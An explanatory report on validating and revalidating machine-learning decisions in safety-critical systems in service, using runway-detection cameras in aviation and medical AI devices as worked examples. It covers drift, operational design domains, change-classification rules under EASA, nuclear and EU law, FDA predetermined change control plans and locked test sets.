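# Validating and revalidating AI decisions in safety-critical systems during operation

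## What it means to validate a machine decision in operation

Validation in operation means showing that a system in service still does what its real use requires. Engineers have long done this for brakes, pumps and autopilots. Machine learning makes it harder because a machine-learning model is a function that a computer derives from example data, so no programmer writes out its rules. Developers now use such models in aircraft, road vehicles, medical devices and industrial plants, where a wrong output can injure someone.

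Regulators and developers test these systems before approving them, but good performance in the tests may not last. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, lists several reasons: operating conditions change, data quality deteriorates, components upstream of the model fail, and the relationships the model learned stop holding. Many of the resulting failures are silent. The system stays available and returns well-formed answers, but the answers get worse.

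Some aircraft systems find the runway in a camera image. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 02, 2024), which is early guidance and not yet law, works through one that Daedalean developed for light aircraft flying by day in good visibility. The system uses a forward-looking camera as its only external sensor and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is, sideways and vertically, from the intended descent path. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three stages of such a system. A detector draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's corners inside the box, and a third computes the aircraft's position from the corners. The third stage can use ordinary geometry without machine learning.

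### The terms

Validation shows that a system does what its real use requires, while verification shows only that it meets its written specification. If the specification requires an accurate bounding box on 98% of test images, a reviewer can verify that by counting. Validation must establish whether 98% is enough for a pilot descending in a crosswind, and whether box accuracy was the right requirement. Machine-learning developers also use the word more narrowly, calling the data on which they tune a model's settings during development a "validation data set". A good score on that data is not evidence that the system suits its real use.

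Revalidation means validating a machine's decisions again, fully or partly, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold. A partial revalidation may be small, covering only one airport or one season, for example.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions for which developers designed a system or model. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to road vehicles in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. EASA uses the term for the learned component and "operational domain" for the whole system around it. For example, the ODD of the runway detector by Bougacha and colleagues requires the aircraft to be between 6,000 m and 280 m from the runway threshold and within 3° of the centreline. The aircraft may bank up to 30° when far out but only 10° over about the last 2,500 m. The runway must have the standard threshold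 markings, and the weather must be optimal.

Writing such a list is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a method on the grounds that developers have no further guidance on how to define either domain. Christensen and colleagues stress that any ODD only approximates real conditions. EASA uses the word "novelty" for an input that satisfies every parameter in the ODD but would fall outside it if the ODD included a parameter that its writers left out. For example, an ODD that covers only distance, angle, time of day and weather would admit images from a camera with insects on its lens.

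Drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives, or in the relation between those inputs and the right answer. An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike the model's training data. For example, one image of a snow-covered runway may be out of distribution, and if such images become common over a winter, that change is drift.

### Why a test result belongs to its test data

Engineers can read conventional landing software and work out from its rules what it will do at values nobody tested. Because nobody can read a neural network's numerical weights this way, the evidence for a learned model is largely statistical. Developers run the model on images kept out of training and count the errors. That count estimates the error rate only for images that arise in the same way and proportions as the test images. EASA includes this limit in its definition of "generalisation capability",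 which is the ability to perform well on unseen data from the same distribution as the training set.

Suppose each weather condition *c* makes up a share *p(c)* of all approaches, and the model errs at a rate *e(c)* in that condition. Its average error rate is the sum of *p(c) × e(c)* over all conditions. For example, suppose a detector errs on 1% of approaches in clear weather and 10% in haze. If haze rises from 5% of approaches to 30%, and all other approaches are in clear weather, the average error rate rises from 1.45% to 3.7%.

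| Per 10,000 approaches | Haze on 5% | Haze on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in clear weather | 95 | 70 |
| Errors in haze | 50 | 300 |
| All errors | 145 | 370 |
| Average error rate | 1.45% | 3.7% |

The average error rate is about two and a half times what it was, although the model has not changed and performs as well in each kind of weather as before. A certificate that quoted 1.45% would still report the test result accurately, but that figure would no longer be the error rate in service.

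An operator who knows the error rate in each condition can correct for a new mix of conditions by recomputing the average. This requires somebody to record the weather, and it assumes that the new haze is no thicker than the haze in the tests. It also relies on the haze error rate, which is estimated from the fewest images. If the developers tested 1,000 images in the original proportions, only 50 showed haze. Five errors in 50 images are compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 22% (a 95% confidence interval). With haze on 30% of approaches, the average error rate could therefore be between about 1.7% and 7.2%, even with the clear-weather rate fixed at 1%. The uncertainty is wider still if the images resemble one another, as images of the same runway do.

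In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small runway detector on synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 others. It made an error on 20.2% of them. When the researchers added artificial fog to the same images at three strengths, the error rate rose to 24%, 26% and 29%. The increase is more useful than the rates themselves, which are a poor guide to a commercial product because the researchers counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one or drew the box too loosely. Artificial camera noise at its highest strength raised the error rate to 82%, although the strengths of fog and noise are not comparable. The conditions that matter to a model therefore include the state of its own sensor.

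A written ODD does not guarantee that the data match it. Dario and colleagues checked their published training set against the approach geometry in their ODD, found only about 64% of the images inside it, and discarded the rest. The ODD also required clear daylight, but the images had no weather data to check this against.

### When the right answer changes

In the haze example, the inputs changed but the right answers did not, because a hazy image of a runway still shows the runway in the same place. Statisticians write the distribution of inputs as *P(x)* and the distribution of right answers for a given input as *P(y | x)*. More haze changes *P(x)*. The second kind of drift changes *P(y | x)*, so the same input now has a different right answer.

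Suppose a mechanic replaces the camera lens with one whose focal length is 5% longer, and nobody updates the calibration. The system infers distance from how large the runway appears, so when the runway is 2,100 m away, the system now estimates 2,000 m. The detector still places its box and the corners correctly, but the software computes the wrong position from them, and the image looks normal.

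A change in inputs can be detected from the inputs themselves, but detecting a change in the right answer requires an independent source of truth. EASA's runway case proposes using recorded inputs to check the assumptions about their distribution, and comparing outputs with satellite positioning and, where the airport has one, the radio-based instrument landing system. Runways without that radio system allow one fewer check, and they are arguably where a pilot would most want a camera's help.

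The term "semantic shift" can be misleading here, because it often describes a change in inputs. Dario and colleagues, following common usage in the field, use it when the content of a scene changes, for instance when a new class of object appears.

### This output, or this system

People who ask whether a machine decision is valid could be asking whether a pilot may act on this output now or whether the system may stay in service. People often mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

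EASA's breakdown of the runway system separates checks made during an approach from assessment across many flights. During the approach, one function determines whether to enable the system's output, and another signals when the pilot should abort the landing. Both have seconds at most in which to act. Under a separate objective, the applicant identifies which data to record for the continuing safety assessment. That assessment draws on many flights and may lead to a restriction, a repair or a return to bench testing.

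An output can be unusable even though the system is sound. For example, low sun may dazzle the camera for two seconds, so that the system rightly withholds its position and the pilot looks out of the window. The system's performance can also worsen without any single output revealing it. If the frequency of haze rises from 5% to 30% in one season, each approach may still pass whatever check the system applies, even though the average error rate has more than doubled. EASA's definition of the ODD covers the "range and distribution" of the operating parameters, so such an increase would be a departure from the design conditions even if the permitted range included haze. It would not count as a departure if the definition covered only the range.

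Approval does not show that any single output is correct either. A system with an acceptable average error rate of 1.45% is still wrong 145 times in 10,000, and a pilot cannot tell from the average whether the current approach is one of those cases.

Service data can bear on both questions. *EASA Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026) lists performance monitoring alongside verification and validation as part of the evidence that a system works safely in its declared domain. Naveed and colleagues likewise cite a description of monitoring as continuous verification and validation under actual operating conditions, but their review suggests that this remains largely an aim. Of the 78 sources they reviewed that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live production.

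### One decision in five links

A machine decision starts with a sensed condition and passes through model output, human review and action before it has a physical consequence. One example is an aircraft on the runway centreline, 2,000 m from the threshold, in thin haze.

The sensed condition is the camera's low-contrast image, which depends on both the haze and the lens. The system produces its output from this image. Suppose it misjudges the aircraft's direction from the runway by one degree and reports the aircraft 35 m left of the centreline. In the human review, the pilot compares the display with the view ahead. The action may be a turn to the right, a decision to ignore the display, or a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away). The physical consequence is where the aircraft ends up. The edge of a 45 m wide runway is 22.5 m from the centreline, so a 35 m error that persisted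 to touchdown would put the aircraft on the grass.

Most errors will not get that far, because a pilot who can see the runway will disregard a display that contradicts it. A correct output can also lead to a bad outcome if the pilot misreads it. The safety of the landing therefore depends on all five links, while the model's accuracy concerns only the second. The links can also change even if the model does not. EASA places the runway system in its lowest category of automation because it gives the pilot information without suggesting an action. If a designer connected the same output to an autopilot, the pilot's review would shrink or disappear, and EASA notes that the safety assessment should then consider more severe failures.

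Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring concentrates on inference, the step from prepared input to model output, and that none of their 94 sources covers an entire production system. To find out why an aircraft left the runway, someone would need a decision record that connects all five links in the chain.

### Who could do the validating

Four candidates could validate a machine's decisions in operation, but each lacks some of the evidence needed. An independent assessor can examine the design, the test evidence and the developer's working methods, but sees the conditions the system meets after approval only if somebody reports them. The developer knows the model and its training data and can collect records from a whole fleet, but seldom learns the right answer for each case in service. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the model's inputs, internal state or outputs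 while the system runs. It has access to every decision as it happens, but usually has no independent source for the right answer. The human operator, such as a pilot, can look out of the window and knows the purpose of the flight, but cannot inspect the model's workings or notice an error rate rising slowly across thousands of other flights.

Each of the four has defenders who would give it the main role. They disagree on four questions. Can anyone detect drift before it causes harm? What should force revalidation when the model itself has not changed? Who may narrow or stop operation, and do they use that power? Can an investigator trace a decision from the sensor to its physical consequence?

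## View one: an independent assessor approves a fixed system and re-approves each significant change

In the oldest approach to validation, an outside assessor examines a system before it enters service and approves one exact version. If anyone later proposes a change that could affect safety, the assessor examines the system again. Aviation and nuclear power have worked roughly this way for decades, and the approach's defenders see no reason to exempt machine learning. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the label "AI" does not justify less control or understanding. It wants regulators to certify AI systems to the same standards as anything else in civil aviation.

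### Why freeze the model

A model is frozen if nobody alters its weights after approval. The same image then produces the same output, provided the hardware and surrounding software also stay the same. An assessor can repeat the developer's tests and expect the same results. An investigator can feed a recorded image back into the model two years later and reproduce the output the pilot saw. Parts of the aviation industry already build systems this way. An industry speaker in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* describes models trained offline that do not learn on the aircraft and do their one job "the same way every time".

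Freezing the system also lets evidence accumulate. Suppose a runway detector completes 3,000 test approaches without an error. If those approaches are independent and representative of real use, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 0.1%. (For *n* error-free trials, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.) If the developer retrains the model after every 500 approaches, each version has at most 500 approaches of its own, which raises the limit to about 0.6%. The versions may be similar enough for the older results to count, but somebody has to make that argument and somebody else should check it.

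An outside examiner has less to lose by finding a fault than the developer, who has to delay its product and pay for the repair. Even a scrupulous developer tends to test for the conditions its engineers designed for, because those are the ones they thought of. A team that overlooked insects on the lens when writing the ODD will probably overlook them again when choosing test images. An outsider may also miss them, but probably for a different reason.

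Re-approval also makes someone responsible for every change, because somebody has to apply for approval, state what the change affects and sign the evidence. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the legal duties of its provider. A company that buys such a system and substantially modifies it by retraining therefore cannot leave responsibility for the result to the seller.

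### How independent the assessor has to be

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems in industry, distinguishes three degrees of independence. An independent person took no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it, but may belong to the same department. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation is also separate in its management and resources. The degree required rises with the safety integrity level, a scale from 1 to 4 of how reliably a safety function must work.

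| Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | Person |
| 2 | Person, or department if the design is novel or complex |
| 3 | Department, or organisation if the design is novel or complex |
| 4 | Organisation |

At levels 2 and 3, the choice also depends on how much experience the developer has with similar designs. A neural network in a safety function is usually novel and complex, so the stricter option should normally apply.

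Even the highest degree of independence is weaker than it sounds, because the standard allows a large manufacturer to use an internal body as its "independent organisation" if that body's management and resources are separate enough from development. The standard also does not prevent the developer from paying the assessor. It is therefore only partly true that the assessor does not profit from the result. A commercial assessor earns nothing from sales of the product but may hope for another contract from the developer. A public authority has less reason to please an applicant.

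A similar doubt applies to the rules that an authority enforces, because some of the firms that will have to satisfy EASA's AI rules helped to write them. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the group that helped develop EASA's proposal included Amazon, Thales, CAE and Boeing, along with the US Federal Aviation Administration. EASA needs such companies' expertise, and it opened the proposal to public comment.

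Independence is also of little use if an authority cannot evaluate a neural network, because it then has to accept the developer's explanation of it. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA suggests that each authority ask what expertise, audit access and test evidence it needs, what it can review directly, and what may need independent assessment.

### Which changes count as significant

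Regulators can't re-approve an aircraft every time a mechanic replaces a bulb, so they have rules for sorting changes by importance. Under the aviation, nuclear and EU rules, the party that wants a change usually classifies it first, so the assessor may never examine a change that this party has classed as unimportant.

**Aircraft.** Under Part 21, the European rules for design approval, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on mass, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. Under EASA's guidance, a change is likely to be major if the applicant needs a new method of showing compliance, if much of the original evidence needs reassessing, or if the change affects a function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

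A design organisation that EASA has approved can classify changes and approve minor ones itself. Major changes normally go to EASA. The applicant must then determine whether a major change is also "significant", meaning that it changes the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or that the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. A significant change generally has to meet today's certification standards instead of those in force when EASA first approved the aircraft. If the redesign is so extensive that EASA would have to investigate almost everything again, the applicant needs a new type certificate, which is the approval of an aircraft design.

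**Nuclear plants.** The US rule 10 CFR 50.59 allows a plant's operator to make a change without the regulator's permission if the change passes a series of tests. In the form that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave the rule in 1999, the operator needs a licence amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications in the plant's licence. If it would not, the operator screens the change. Does it adversely affect a function described in the plant's safety analysis report, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or the analysis showing that the function works? If not, the operator can proceed. Otherwise the operator must answer eight questions in writing:

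1. Would an accident that the report analyses become more than minimally more frequent?
2. Would a malfunction of safety equipment become more than minimally more likely?
3. Would the consequences of such an accident become more than minimally worse?
4. Would the consequences of such a malfunction become more than minimally worse?
5. Could a type of accident occur that the report does not analyse?
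6. Could safety equipment malfunction with a result that the report does not analyse?
7. Would the change exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material?
8. Would it depart from the report's method of evaluation?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the operator must apply for an amendment. The questions are more specific than the aviation test, and the sixth is especially useful for machine learning because it covers how equipment fails as well as how often. One weakness of the rule is that the operator compares each change with a safety report that already includes the earlier ones, so small increases can add up. Ten changes that each raise an error rate by 5% together raise it by 63%.

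Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if the same customer keeps using the system. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, similar to the pre-approved change plans used for medical devices.

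The new assessment does not have to be independent. For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in road traffic and electricity supply, the provider assesses its own compliance. For AI built into a product such as a lift, the provider follows the procedure in that product's legislation, which often involves an outside body.

### Where the AI Act applies, and when

Much of transport lies outside these provisions. Under Article 2(2), the Act applies to civil aviation, motor vehicles, motorcycles, tractors, railways and marine equipment almost entirely through those sectors' own legislation. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 108 sets this duty for aviation, and EASA presents its current proposal as a response to those requirements, which are in Chapter III,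 Section 2. The provisions on substantial modification are elsewhere in the Act, so aviation keeps its own division into minor and major changes.

Where the Act does apply directly, the high-risk duties have not started, and the EU has postponed them from the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027. Prompt Media's *UE vrea să simplifice normele privind IA* (2026), a Romanian report on the political agreement, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The agreement also clarified how the Act interacts with the machinery rules, to avoid duplicate requirements. The EU Council gave final approval in late June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the National Law Review reported that the changes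 entered into force on 27 July.

Under Article 111, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. An owner who wants to avoid the Act therefore has a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even if it needs improving.

### A new camera and the same model

Suppose the manufacturer stops making the camera in the runway system and offers a replacement with the same weight, mounting and resolution, and better performance in low light. The model is unchanged, but the new camera sharpens edges automatically and renders contrast differently, so the detector receives images unlike those in its training and test data. It may handle them well or badly. The camera-noise tests by Dario and colleagues showed that a change in image quality alone can matter a great deal.

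In aviation, this change is probably major. The evidence for the detector consists of images from the old camera, or images made to resemble them. Much of that evidence needs reassessing, which points towards "major" under EASA's guidance. An engineer who thinks of the camera as an ordinary part might class the change as minor, because the new camera weighs the same and exceeds the old specification. The design organisation could justify "minor" by showing that the detector performs equally well on images from both cameras, but this would take much of the revalidation that a major change requires. The swap is unlikely to be "significant" in the Part 21 sense unless the original certification assumed something about the camera that no longer holds.

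For the nuclear rule, suppose a US plant uses a camera and a model to read a pressure gauge, and its safety report describes staff acting on the reading. The operator plans to replace the camera. Screening considers only adverse effects, so the operator might stop there because it considers the new camera better. But suppose the old camera showed a black picture when the lighting failed, so everyone knew the reading was missing, while the new one brightens the dark image until the model returns a plausible but wrong number. If the safety report analyses only a missing reading, the answer to the sixth question is "yes" and the operator needs a licence amendment. If the new camera fails in the same way as the old one and the other answers are "no", the operator can install it without seeking approval.

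The AI Act would not apply directly to the aircraft, but it could apply to a lift in which a camera and model stop the doors from closing on a passenger. The lift's intended purpose has not changed, so the swap is a substantial modification only if the provider did not plan for it and it affects compliance, for instance with the Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness. "Affects" might cover any measurable change in accuracy, or only a fall below the level the Act requires. The Act's preamble supports the stricter first reading, since it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example.

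Under all three rules, then, the answer depends on how the model performs with the new camera, which nobody can learn from the camera's data sheet. A sharper image can still be unlike anything in the training data, so engineers can't rely on their usual habit of treating a part with better specifications as a safe replacement. The safest practice would be to treat the sensor as part of the model when classifying changes. The boundaries designers draw may not encourage this. EASA groups a model with its pre- and post-processing into an "AI/ML constituent", but a camera may fall outside that group as a conventional component. A supplier might even replace the image sensor inside the camera without changing the part number, and then the change rule works only if the supplier tells somebody.

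### How far EASA has gone

EASA applies a cautious version of this view to machine learning. Aviation assigns each component a development assurance level, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, down through D, where its effects would be slight. In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA says it will not at first accept any learned constituent that contains an item at level A or B, or at the corresponding levels in air traffic management. For unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only level D and its equivalents.

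EASA attributes the cap to limited operational experience and the lack of accepted ways to meet some of its hardest objectives. In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes give a component a lower assurance level because an independent component backs it up, but Issue 02 does not allow this for items inside a learned constituent. EASA intends to revisit these limits as experience grows.

The cap is sensible because it limits the harm a mistaken approval could do. It also gives some support to critics of outside assessment, because EASA does not yet claim it can examine a learned component thoroughly enough to rely on it where failure would be catastrophic.

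In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes general standards for trustworthy AI in aviation. As EASA describes it in Halldale, the proposal does not permit models to learn during operation in certified environments. Developers must train them offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented change process.

None of this is binding yet. Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A planned second proposal would apply the general standards to individual parts of aviation. According to EASA's terms of reference, the work affects regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers' licences, aerodromes and ground handling, among others.

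EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement, the new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge; and advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. It may also loosen the approach to assurance levels. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters, describes a one-level reduction for systems that demonstrably make flying safer overall. The reduction would not be available where failure could be catastrophic, and an EASA board would judge each case.

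In the meantime, EASA can apply the concept paper's guidance to individual certification projects. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, described one such project, an AI-based system for detecting other aircraft. He said EASA might certify the system early in 2026 and that it would be under continuous safety assessment once in service. It is unclear whether EASA has since certified it. AVweb's September account of EASA's AI conference does not mention a certificate, but it focuses on other products.

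### When the world changes and the product does not

The main objection to this view is that re-approval starts with a change to the product, but operating conditions can change while the product stays the same. Suppose EASA approves the runway detector, its owner freezes it, and haze then rises from 5% of approaches to 30%, as in the earlier example. The average error rate more than doubles, but nobody has modified the aircraft, so there is no change to classify. Part 21 treats the failure of an original assumption as a sign that a change is significant, but the question comes up only when someone applies to change the design. EASA warns that AI systems may be sensitive to changes in their operating context.

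Defenders can answer that the approval never covered the new conditions, because the assessor approved the system for a stated ODD and an operator who flies outside it is misusing an approved product. This is a good answer when the ODD's boundary is easy to see. For example, if the ODD requires standard threshold markings and an airport repaints its runway in another style, pilots should stop using the system there, and the system doesn't need re-approval. The answer fails when the ODD always permitted haze and haze has become more common, or when the writers of the ODD left out the condition that matters.

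A better approach is to give the assessor information from the system's operation. Under EASA's proposal, as Halldale reports it, organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The European Cockpit Association goes further and wants periodic reassessment to keep systems in line with operational needs, even when nothing in the product has changed. Under the AI Act, certificates from outside bodies last at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system. EASA can also issue an airworthiness directive to order corrective action on aircraft already in service.

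These measures largely meet the objection, but they change the assessor's position. Before approval, the assessor can demand a test and watch it. Once the system is in service, the assessor judges records collected by the developer and the operators, who again have something to lose by reporting a fault. The assessor's independence at approval does little to help if the evidence that would prompt a reassessment comes only from them.

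Suppose the records are honest, and in response the developer trains a new model that halves the error rate in haze. With haze on 30% of approaches, the new model would prevent 150 errors per 10,000 approaches. But new weights are a change to the approved design, and the assessor has good reason to examine them. If the retraining also raised the clear-weather error rate from 1% to 2%, it would add 70 errors and cancel almost half the benefit. The old model stays on the aircraft until the assessor finishes. If re-approval takes a year, pilots spend that year using a model with a weakness in haze that the developer has already found and may well know how to fix.

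## View two: the developer should validate continuously under a plan agreed in advance

Defenders of the second view object to that year's delay. Suppose the aircraft carrying the runway detector make a total of 200,000 approaches a year, 30% of them in haze. If the retrained model prevents 150 errors per 10,000 approaches, waiting a year for it allows 3,000 errors that the developer already knew how to prevent. The defenders propose that the developer and the regulator agree in advance which changes the developer may make and what tests each must pass. The developer can then release an improvement as soon as it passes.

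The developer is also best placed to find the fault, because it can run a recorded image from any customer through every version of the model. An assessor would need the same images and models to reach the same conclusion, and would reach it later.

Experience with medical devices suggests that approval leaves many faults undetected. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them in 182 recall events, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

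Re-approval can also discourage manufacturers from improving a model at all. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* that EU manufacturers often sell a model that never changes, because an update may require a new conformity assessment, with its paperwork and cost. One author works for Philips, which makes medical devices, but the incentive they describe is plausible.

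### What a change plan contains

The United States has the most developed version of such an agreement. Under US device law, the FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. In 2022 Congress authorised the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to accommodate devices that change. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

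The FDA published its advice in December 2024 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. In the current version, from August 2025, the agency asks for the same three parts.

**The description of modifications** lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. "Retrain the existing network on images from two more scanner models, keeping sensitivity at 90% or above" is closer to what the agency asks for than "Improve the model with new data", which would be too vague. The manufacturer should also state whether people or software will install the change and whether every device will receive the same one. FDA Law Blog (2025) also lists the timing of the change, the share of installed devices affected and anything users have to do.

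**The modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four elements:

- Data management covers where new images come from, who labels them and how the manufacturer keeps test images apart from training images.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and by what method.
- Performance evaluation covers the tests and the pass marks, which the manufacturer fixes in advance.
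- Update procedures cover how the new version reaches users and how they learn what has changed.

**The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks. For example, retraining on images from a new scanner could make the model worse on images from the old one. If the assessment identifies that risk, the protocol needs a test on those older scanner images.

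A plan could cover the camera replacement that caused problems under the first view. The developer would name the new camera, or a class of cameras, and commit to testing the detector on images from it. Developers of radiology software already make similar plans. According to the preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, compatibility with more equipment and retraining on new data are among the most common planned changes.

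### What falls outside the plan

A PCCP covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that the plan gives no blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The FDA will consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, but suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go.

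If a change is not in the plan, the manufacturer follows the ordinary rules, which may or may not require a submission. If the change is in the plan but the manufacturer did not follow the protocol, it will likely need a new submission. For example, if the protocol requires test images from three hospitals and the manufacturer could get them from only two, it can't release the update under the plan, however good the results. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, which allows the FDA to pursue seizure or an injunction. Rewriting the plan usually requires a submission too.

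The rules also limit how far small losses can accumulate. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a PCCP, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan. A changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

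The European position is less settled. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's exemption for changes determined in advance does not specify how much detail the provider must give. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding PCCPs to EU medical device law, and legislators were still working on the proposal in August 2026. Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposal but note that developers of innovative AI often can't anticipate the changes they will need.

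### A retrained classifier and its locked test set

Suppose a company sells a classifier that examines photographs of skin for melanoma. Its sensitivity is the share of melanomas it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless lesions it leaves unflagged. The plan lets the company retrain the classifier on new photographs if the new version reaches at least 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity on a locked test set, which nobody may alter or use for training. The set has 200 photographs of melanomas and 800 of harmless lesions.

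| Version | Melanomas flagged | Harmless lesions cleared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved model | 182 of 200 (91%) | 656 of 800 (82%) | In use |
| Retrained model A | 190 of 200 (95%) | 624 of 800 (78%) | Rejected |
| Retrained model B | 186 of 200 (93%) | 664 of 800 (83%) | Released |

Model A finds eight more melanomas than the approved model but raises false alarms from 144 to 176. It would have passed a plan that set a limit only on sensitivity. Model B passes both limits, but finding 186 of 200 melanomas is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 89% to 96%. A stricter plan would require the bottom of that range to be above 90%, which means finding at least 189 of the 200.

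The test is most informative the first time the company uses it. A retrained model with a true sensitivity of 88% ought to fail, but it has a 23% chance of flagging 180 or more of these 200 melanomas and so passing. If the company retrains five times, gets a model of that quality each time and releases the first one that passes, its chance of releasing a substandard model could be as high as 72%. The real figure would be lower, because models trained on similar photographs tend to miss the same melanomas, but still above 23%.

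This can happen without anyone cheating. After each failure, the engineers may look at the melanomas the model missed and collect more training photographs like them. The model's score on the same 200 melanomas will then rise by more than its performance on new patients. The FDA says test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites, but a test set can meet both conditions even when it is being used for the tenth time. A plan can reduce the problem by limiting the number of attempts, telling the engineers only whether the model passed, and replacing some of the photographs each year.

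Replacing a locked test set also matters because the set reflects conditions at the time it was collected. If the company retrains because clinics have bought new cameras, a test set of photographs from the old cameras cannot show whether the retraining worked.

An update to Fibresolve illustrates both problems. Fibresolve is software that examines CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, before doctors use invasive tests. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports on version 2, which adds a second neural network and takes account of the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. At least one author is affiliated with the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

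The preset limits were a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The company also had to show that neither figure was more than ten percentage points worse than in version 1. The regulator's approval of these limits is hard to interpret without the clinical context. Many of these patients would otherwise face a biopsy, so a test that identifies only a minority of cases can still be useful if it raises few false alarms.

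Version 2 met the limits. It identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and the published counts imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. Two equally accurate models would split ten disagreements at least that unevenly about 11% of the time, so the result is good evidence that version 2 is not much worse but weak evidence that it is better. The paper likewise describes the improvement as modest and not statistically significant.

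All 300 patients came from the study that supported the original authorisation. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because differences between patients cancel out, and a single reuse probably does little harm. But Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues list the reuse as a limitation, since it is not a new independent validation. The scans also came from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018, so they can't show how version 2 performs on a scanner released in 2024.

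### Keeping the safety argument up to date

A PCCP governs changes that the developer chooses to make. To find out whether the system needs changing, the developer has to compare the claims it made before approval with what happens in service. An assurance case sets out those claims. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it breaks a broad claim such as "this system is safe enough for daytime approaches" into narrower ones that somebody can check.

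UL 4600, a US safety standard first published in 2020 for autonomous vehicles and similar products, requires developers to keep such an argument current using safety performance indicators. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon University engineer who led its drafting, explains that each indicator combines a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the argument. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. An ordinary performance indicator, such as the average number of trips per day, is not tied to a safety claim in this way.

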